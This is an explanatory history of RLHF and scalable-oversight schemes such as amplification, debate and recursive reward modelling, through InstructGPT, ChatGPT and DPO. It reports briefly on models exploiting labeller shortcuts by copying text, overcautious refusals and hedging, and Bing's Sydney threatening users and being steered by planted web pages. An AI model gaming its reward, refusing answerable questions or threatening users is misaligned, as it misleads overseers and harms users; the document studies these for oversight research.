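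With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. Depending on the task, a person's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as a program's perfect ones. But on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, people's answers worked better than the program's. People were following instructions to prefer robots that were standing upright, which proved a helpful hint.

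Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were less consistent. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the system outscored one that used a comparable algorithm to train on the real score. In Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game confused the human overseers.

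The researchers also tried goals that had no score, and gave the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300, though changes in the background disrupted this.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, the paper concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

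Each curve for human feedback came from a single training run, and on two of the robotics tasks one of the authors gave the feedback instead of contractors, so small differences between methods don't mean much. DeepMind's follow-up work on Atari in 2018 found that the learned reward tracked the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider, and badly in others, such as Breakout. Still, the 2017 experiments were good evidence for the cheap-feedback assumption on tasks that are easy to judge, such as whether a robot has landed on its feet.

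The 2017 paper supports half of Christiano's later account. It treats the cost of human feedback as the main obstacle and claims to offer the first evidence that learning from preferences can scale economically to state-of-the-art systems. But its main text never mentions amplification. Its stated long-run aim is to make learning from human preferences no harder than learning from a programmed score.

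### Recursive reward modelling

The plans for going further appeared in 2018. Leike and colleagues described DeepMind's plan, which they called recursive reward modelling. It starts by training an agent, $A_1$, with ordinary RLHF. $A_1$ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, $A_2$, while $A_2$ is training. $A_2$ helps judge $A_3$, and so on.

One of their examples is an AI that learns to write fantasy novels. A person who had to read a whole novel for each piece of feedback could review only a few. Simpler agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose, and the person could use their reports to judge the novel. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the simpler agents with RLHF.

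Leike and colleagues developed this method mostly independently, but they call it an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. It is close to the version of amplification that Christiano preferred.

In the 2018 amplification experiments, $H$ broke the question into subquestions. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert could ask for the country's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. With recursive reward modelling, by contrast, the agent can reach its answer by any method, and the person only has to break up the task of evaluating that answer.

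This requires less of people if judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues list this as one of their two basic assumptions and acknowledge exceptions. A yes-or-no answer without an explanation can be as hard to check as to work out, though adding an explanation usually makes checking easier.

The person's checks also have to cover everything that matters. If helpers assess a transit plan's cost and passenger numbers but not its noise, the agent can run trains past bedrooms all night to improve the other two. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for gaps in it. They left open whether mistakes would grow from one agent to the next, which is also a central worry about amplification.

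The first challenge DeepMind's researchers listed was whether people could provide enough feedback for a model to learn the right reward. A year after the backflip experiment, they still considered this unsettled for harder tasks.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, also wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, but by a different route. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model to argue against a copy of itself in a zero-sum game. Both copies see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy said the most useful true things.

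"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice had a reason to raise the passport problem, so the judge didn't need to think of it. The method relies on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

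To see how much this could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast program $H$ that outputs true or false. They then ask which questions the program could settle with different kinds of help:

| What the judge does | Formula | Complexity class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers question $q$ alone | $H(q)$ | P | Imitating people |
| Checks a proposed answer $x$ | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP | RLHF |
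| Hears $x$ and one objection $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | Debate with two statements |
| Hears a long exchange | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE | Debate with many statements |

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is", and $\forall$ means "for every". In the third row, Alice wins if she has an answer that survives every objection Bob could raise. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

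A weak judge can settle a big question, such as how many primes there are below one million. The answer is 78,498, but suppose Alice claims it is 78,499. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so she must give a false count for at least one half to reach her total. Bob picks a half with a false count, and they split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

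People make mistakes that $H$ doesn't, and no real network argues perfectly. In the paper's only experiment, two agents revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, each trying to convince a classifier that could see only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined through long adversarial games, which resemble debate, or through deep recursion, which resembles amplification. Christiano and Irving thought the two methods would probably succeed or fail together.

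In amplification, a person has to come up with useful subquestions, or at least show a model how to. In debate, the opponent does this by finding the weak points, so the method might still work when no human could find the right question. Debate can also take fewer steps. Picking the best of 1,000 holidays by comparing pairs takes an amplification tree ten levels deep. In a debate, one debater names a holiday and the other wins by naming a better one.

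Debate needs a reward model, as RLHF does, because people can't judge every practice debate. Irving and colleagues proposed training one like the 2017 model to judge most of them. They also presented RLHF as the level just below debate, for tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. Their proposal came almost five years before Christiano's defence of RLHF, and it supports his claim that the more advanced schemes depended on learning from judgments that are hard to obtain. Not all of those schemes depended on RLHF itself, however. The 2018 amplification experiments also limited how many answers they needed from an expert, but they used imitation instead of a reward model.

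Debate later received a lot of theoretical attention. The original argument could require an honest debater to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate that avoid this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) still presents debate as a proposal with open research problems.

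### Waiting for language models

Amplification and debate both need people and models to discuss complicated things, and in 2017 the models couldn't yet do this. Christiano planned to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and build a first amplification prototype with language models around the end of that year. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimates that both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him try RLHF on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. In the meantime, the amplification paper tested its method on permutations and graphs.

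Irving was even more convinced that language was the most important area to work on, and in 2018 he started a larger team. It had to build much of its own infrastructure while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, an early large language model. The team published its first results in 2019.

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, cheerfully in one task and with vivid physical description in the other. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, so they only had to read the passage once for each set of four.

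After 5,000 of these comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's descriptive writing to the original's 86% of the time, and its cheerful writing 88% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model to score well on a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Labellers preferred the model trained on human feedback to this one 77% of the time.

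This was about as much feedback as training on one Atari game had needed, though the output was far more complicated. The pretrained model had probably already learned much of what makes writing cheerful, so training on the comparisons mainly had to get it to produce such writing. Leike and colleagues had suggested the year before that a system with broad, human-like concepts might need much less feedback than one learning from scratch.

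### The summariser that copied

The other two tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for each of their largest runs, and the results looked impressive at first glance. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news.

The model mostly copied sentences from the text it was summarising. In its summaries of Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences came straight from the original, and in its summaries of news articles 98% did. It had learned to skip greetings and other unhelpful openings, but labellers still slightly preferred a simpler method that copied the first three sentences.

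The one advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model, 26 of the copying model's summaries contained only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The imitating model paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or mixed up sentences. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. Whenever the original model happened to copy, its summary was accurate, so training rewarded copying.

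That doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the original is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, but labellers agreed with the researchers less than half the time. The team also collected comparisons continuously during training, so by the time it spotted a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

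This failure of evaluation was slightly different from the one amplification was meant to fix. The labellers needed better instructions, more time or closer supervision, rather than a tree of assistants.

The team also once trained a model with a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write natural text that labellers would dislike. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

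The paper's conclusion is the best evidence from the time for Christiano's account. It calls direct human preferences a step toward amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. It argues that all three require people and models to communicate, and that people communicate complex ideas in language. So Christiano and seven co-authors had published the plan to go further more than three years before he defended it.

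But the same conclusion also gives a reason, unrelated to amplification, to use human feedback. When language models write at length, they make mistakes that imitation alone can't correct, and automatic measures of quality are poor substitutes for human opinion. Human feedback would make models more capable as well as safer, so OpenAI had grounds to keep developing RLHF even if no later scheme worked.

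### Better labels, better summaries

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In its next paper, Stiennon and colleagues went back to summarisation, using larger models and working much more closely with the labellers. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. Collecting comparisons in batches also left time to catch mistakes.

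The researchers also trained on Reddit posts instead of news. Copying the first few sentences summarises a news article well but a Reddit post poorly. Labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these ratings themselves. Some of the labellers' apparent laziness in 2019 may therefore have been sound judgment that the reference summaries were weak.

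When choosing between two summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labels had become about as good a guide to a researcher's preferences as another researcher's choices would have been.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model even more often. Those summaries tended to be longer, which labellers liked, but the rate was still about 65% after correcting for length. The same model also summarised news articles well without training on news.

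Human judgment was hard to replace with a formula. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Its scores matched labellers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models and about 50% of the time on summaries from the RLHF model, which is no better than chance.

The reward model was biased against shorter summaries. When labellers' edits improved a summary and also shortened it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

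All this took far more work than an hour of watching a robot. Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and training the larger policy took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent spread across many. Even if the labelling had taken only 2,000 hours, that would be nearly two minutes per comparison, where the 2017 contractors had needed a few seconds. A company could easily afford this, so the assumption that feedback was cheap held up. But the time needed for each judgment had already risen steeply for posts that take a minute or two to read, and for a book a person would need hours.

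Christiano's team was already working on that. His *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020) reports that the team's seven members spent 60% of their effort on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, particularly summarising texts longer than the trainers had time to read. In this work, weaker models that read short passages helped oversee stronger ones. The team spent another 20% on conceptual research and experiments with debates between people, and the remaining 20% on applying existing methods to OpenAI's API, through which customers used GPT-3.

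This is stronger evidence of the team's intentions than the closing paragraph of a paper, because it describes their daily work. It also shows that the team was open about its commercial motive. Christiano told applicants that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line", because customers would rather have a model that tried to help them than one that predicted the next word of internet text. He hoped that ideas would move from concepts to prototypes and then into products.

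Yudkowsky had called the summarisation work "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". Christiano quoted this in the advertisement, then added in the comments that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed". As Christiano understood it, Yudkowsky believed the team was moving the hardest problems into the vaguest part of the plan.

The smaller, commercial project soon outgrew the team. Ryan Lowe came to lead it, and it became a separate group, which produced InstructGPT. The remaining members kept working on tasks in which people needed AI help, including summarising whole books. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had set out DeepMind's plan for recursive reward modelling, took over the team.

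## From research method to commercial product, 2021 to 2026

From early 2021, Ryan Lowe's production group and Jan Leike's research group at OpenAI were both building on Christiano's work. Leike had already done this kind of research for four years at DeepMind, as Filan notes in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

The two groups kept working together. Lowe and Leike jointly led InstructGPT, the project that turned RLHF into a product. Christiano was one of the paper's primary authors, although by the time it appeared he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. A few months after he left OpenAI, a reader asked him whether he still thought people interested in alignment research should apply to work there. He replied that his old team still existed under Leike, that similar efforts had started elsewhere in the company, and that he was tentatively "pretty enthusiastic"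 about them.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which isn't the same as following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the paper's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, wrote the story.

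They trained it in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The imitating model then trained against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts from customers. This stage needed no new human labels.

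OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. It chose people who agreed with the researchers' rankings and were good at spotting sensitive content. The contractors ranked several responses at once, which saved a lot of time because ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Even with only four responses per ranking, 33,000 prompts would have produced about 200,000 comparisons.

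Training used reward models with 6 billion parameters for all the policies, even the largest, which had 175 billion. The reward models were kept smaller because those with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable in training.

RLHF made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a second term to what the policy maximises:

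$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The policy is trained to score well on the reward model while still predicting ordinary text well. Adding the second term recovered most of the lost performance. Raising the KL penalty instead of adding this term lowered the reward and never fully fixed the problem.

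Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples of following instructions. They also preferred the finished model 73% of the time to one trained only by imitation, the first stage, which suggests that the rankings and reinforcement learning added a good deal.

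On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. Because InstructGPT was better at following instructions, including bad ones, its responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text.

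The main results measure how much people like the model's responses, which is also what RLHF trains for. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned only the tastes of a few contractors. They hired others who had supplied no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose rankings they were trained on.

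The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The human work was manageable partly because the tasks were small. Half of the prompts in the ranking data were no longer than 64 tokens, a few sentences at most. Of all the prompts, 46% were requests to generate text, such as stories and advertisements, and another 11% were requests to brainstorm.

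In early 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, where earlier versions had been in testing for more than a year. The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of contractors, not to human values in general. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. Training put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted, because the team had not yet tackled the problem of deciding which requests to refuse.

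They also called RLHF "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems", citing amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Working on existing models let them find out which techniques worked, though it didn't expose them to the problems that only superhuman systems would raise. They added that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. This is the competitiveness assumption again, and RLHF had just passed a test of it, while amplification had never been tested in this way.

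### An overseer without helpers

InstructGPT used nearly every part of Christiano's preferred version of amplification, but it left out the copies of the model that help the overseer.

| Part | Amplification with a learned reward | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A person helped by copies of the current model | A contractor working alone |
| Reward model | Predicts their joint judgment | Predicts the contractor's ranking |
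| Policy | Trains against the reward model | Trains against the reward model |
| As the policy improves | The overseer's helpers improve too | The overseer gets better responses to rank |

The difference would matter most when a contractor couldn't judge a response. In amplification, the contractor would then ask the copies for help. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip such cases. Some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak, which was the closest thing to an exception.

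This was a sensible way to collect clean data, but it filtered out the tasks that the evaluation-limit claim is about. A contractor who knew nothing about contract law would skip a question about it, so the reward model would learn from judgments of tasks that contractors understood, such as a story about a bear. InstructGPT's success is therefore very weak evidence about what happens when overseers lack the knowledge to judge a model's output.

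Ouyang and colleagues found a hint that hard tasks might not always need a capable overseer. More than 96% of their data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. If a model can learn from easy examples what following an instruction means, and apply this to hard ones, then nobody has to judge all of the hard ones. But the evidence was a handful of prompts they had picked to illustrate the point, and the model's answer in their printed code example wasn't quite right. They said more research was needed to learn how well this holds up as models become more capable.

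The model also picked up its overseers' habits. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several factors that might affect it. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspected that the contractors had rewarded hedging in general.

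### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. The contractors also ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI ran several rounds of this training.

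Contractors could look at a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's lines. This slightly resembles amplification by imitation, but the contractors used the model to help with drafting, not to split up questions too hard for one person. OpenAI also mentioned no help from a model with the rankings, which were the source of the reward.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described its origins to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024. His team had built WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, and found that people wanted to ask follow-up questions. The team then spent most of 2022 building a conversational assistant on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 finished training that August, and people at OpenAI were so excited about it that they forgot about the chat project for a while.

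Schulman thought the conversational format improved human feedback because labellers already had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like. Earlier models had to complete a text in a helpful way, a poorly defined task that confused both the labellers and the model. With the chatbot format, the model's behaviour became more consistent. OpenAI had improved human judgment by making the task clearer, whereas amplification was supposed to improve it by giving people better help.

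Some of the problems OpenAI listed at ChatGPT's launch came directly from the training method. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Training it to imitate people didn't solve the problem either, since the right answer depends on what the model knows, which may differ from what the person writing the demonstration knows. ChatGPT was also too wordy, partly because contractors preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

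ChatGPT still had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

RLHF was already spreading to other companies, partly because the people who developed it had changed jobs. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had its own RLHF assistant by the spring of 2022. That September, DeepMind described Sparrow, an RLHF chatbot whose developers included Geoffrey Irving, who had also moved from OpenAI.

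### Dropping the reward model

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. It starts from the formula for $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, the policy that RLHF's reward favours. RLHF learns $r$ first and then searches for this policy. But the formula also works in reverse, so that any policy $\pi$ implies a reward, measured against the starting model $\rho$:

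$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, $c(x)$ cancels out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\beta\left[\log\dfrac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)} - \log\dfrac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right)}$$

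The right side contains only probabilities that the two language models assign to responses. The developer can therefore put this formula into the usual cross-entropy loss and train the policy itself to predict the overseer's choices.

At the start of training, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are identical and the predicted chance is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. The prediction rises only to about 53%. Reaching 73% would require shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000. RLHF would shift them by the same factor for a reward difference of 1.

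DPO is simpler to run than RLHF because it needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. However, a reward model can score new responses without further human comparisons. Basic DPO learns only from pairs that someone has compared, so covering the policy's new behaviour requires new comparisons. As with RLHF, these could come from a person helped by copies of the model or from a contractor working alone.

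By the mid-2020s, training on human preferences had become one part of a longer process called post-training, meaning everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers. Instruction tuning is imitation, like InstructGPT's first stage, and models still need it as a foundation. Preference tuning adds information about how whole responses compare with alternatives, and Lambert thinks this makes models more flexible and engaging. It affects qualities that no program can check, such as tone, format and concision.

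Schulman told Patel that post-training accounted for most of a rise of about 100 Elo points between the first release of GPT-4 and the version current in May 2024. At that gap, users would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. He credited more and better data, repeated rounds of releasing models and collecting data, and changes in what the company asked its annotators to do.

AI models also now make some of the preference comparisons that people used to make. Christiano says he and his colleagues discussed this possibility while developing RLHF. They thought models might eventually predict people's judgments well enough for developers to stop collecting new ones. Companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how much of it still comes from people.

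### Who or what made ChatGPT a success

ChatGPT's popularity started an argument about whether safety researchers had sped up AI development by inventing RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

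Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano published this, was baffled. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano answered that three other things mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users instead of serving developers through an API. It had also made the model very easy to try. And the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

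Habryka thought this last claim was probably the main source of their disagreement. He expected that writing good enough examples would be much more trouble, and that imitation would make it harder for developers to stop a chatbot from saying things it shouldn't. He thought this lack of control had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought it was that the underlying models were far weaker.

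OpenAI had by chance released two models that could be compared as an approximate test of this. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate examples, including model responses that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

That result supports him, but OpenAI also said that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the two models may differ in more than the training method. Comparisons on ordinary prompts are also weak evidence of how a model behaves when thousands of users are trying to make it say something appalling, which matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Most importantly, text-davinci-002 learned from responses that people had rated, so the comparison shows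 roughly what reinforcement learning added to human feedback, but not how well a company could have done without that feedback.

The timing of the releases also doesn't show whether ChatGPT became famous because of its chat interface or because of reinforcement learning. Leike has pointed out that the same basic models were on OpenAI's API for almost a year before ChatGPT without causing a comparable stir, which seems like good evidence that the interface mattered. But text-davinci-003, the version trained with reinforcement learning, came out only days before ChatGPT, so nobody found out whether it would have become famous without a chat window.

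Habryka saw another test in the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, Habryka believed it had been trained to imitate chat transcripts without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable".

Sydney is weaker evidence than the comparison between OpenAI's two models. Microsoft may have trained it badly. It repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were also trained without RLHF, did not. It could search the web, and some users posted pages for it to find in order to steer it. Sydney also ran on an early version of GPT-4, not the model behind ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs," even though they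 had gone through the company's full instruction-following process, including reinforcement learning.

Patel also asked Schulman whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own responses, rather than one round of training on human-written answers. He said this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He thought a chat interface on OpenAI's other instruction-following model would also have come fairly close, though that model was less accurate about its own limitations.

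His account suggests that Christiano was right about the algorithm and the interface, and that Habryka was right that plain imitation wouldn't have been enough. A company could probably have replaced the reinforcement learning with something cruder, but replacing the people who said which of the model's responses were good, or how to fix them, would have been much harder.

### Would others have built it?

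Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed, because Habryka was counting all AI investment, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano hadn't realised the definition was so broad. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2% to 5%, and he said he was probably happy to agree. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and suggested something nearer $50 billion for the major companies.

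They still disagreed about how much the investment sped up AI. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this investment was aimed more directly at building such systems than most AI spending, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much more dangerous race. Both figures are guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

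Christiano also argued that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Schulman had turned to language models because of GPT-3, and Christiano expected that he would have built something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that language models needed RLHF to succeed commercially. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano, and pointed out that Anthropic's staff had largely come from OpenAI. Sparrow is not clearly an independent example either, given Irving's history.

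Other researchers were also trying to make language models follow instructions, mostly by other means. Google's FLAN and a project called T0 took public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, rewrote them as instructions, and trained models on the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on versions of both datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time, and to those of the T0-trained model 79% of the time.

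The public datasets were skewed towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Any company that wanted to sell a general assistant would have had the same problem, and asking people to judge the responses is an obvious solution. Florian Böhm's group had already done this for summaries. Christiano's group therefore probably brought RLHF forward by a year or two at most.

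Christiano thought the best argument that his work had done harm was that safety researchers had helped to train large language models in the first place. Dario Amodei has confirmed that OpenAI's research on scaling began in his safety team, partly because the team thought forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously.

He also described an argument, directly relevant to amplification, that his work had achieved less than he hoped. Because most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3, researchers could have waited for RLHF to arrive anyway and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected debate and decomposition to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and thought he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

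## Tests of task decomposition, 2018 to 2022

The 2018 experiments left open whether people could split a question about a real text into small pieces, and whether combining the pieces would produce a better answer. Ought, a non-profit research lab, set out to test this by having people stand in for the model's copies. Christiano had close ties to Ought, and Filan introduces him as a board member.

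Ought studied what it called "factored cognition". Its experiments involved no distillation and, at first, no AI. If people who each see only a small part of a problem can't solve it together, models trained to imitate them probably can't either.

### Ninety seconds each

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In nearly all of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. An app gave each participant one question at a time, along with any information others had passed on. The participant usually had 90 seconds to answer it or write smaller questions for others.

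A person working alone needs five to ten minutes for such a problem. The group needed at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few of the problems it attempted. Ought (2018) thought its participants could learn to solve these problems reliably with more time and practice, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It called the sessions exploratory and didn't offer them as evidence for or against the theory. The time limit had made people frantic, so Ought planned to replace it with a limit on how many characters each person could read and write.

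A second series resembled the relay of short-lived agents that Yudkowsky had imagined. Participants took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually take a computer program to solve. Each person had ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, solving four.

This result is less bad than it sounds, partly because fifteen of the puzzles got fewer than five attempts, or less than 50 minutes of work. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with unlimited time, and people sometimes inherited bugs from strangers. Ought reported no comparison with people working alone for the same total time, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from splitting up the work.

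### From answering to judging

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had required an extremely large tree of subtasks. Like DeepMind's researchers, Ought thought that checking an answer was often easier than finding it. If an expert or an AI could already produce good answers, Ought did not need to rebuild that ability out of small steps. A judgment of which answer is better can also serve as a reward for training. Ought's new approach was therefore closer to RLHF with a better overseer than it was to the 2018 algorithm.

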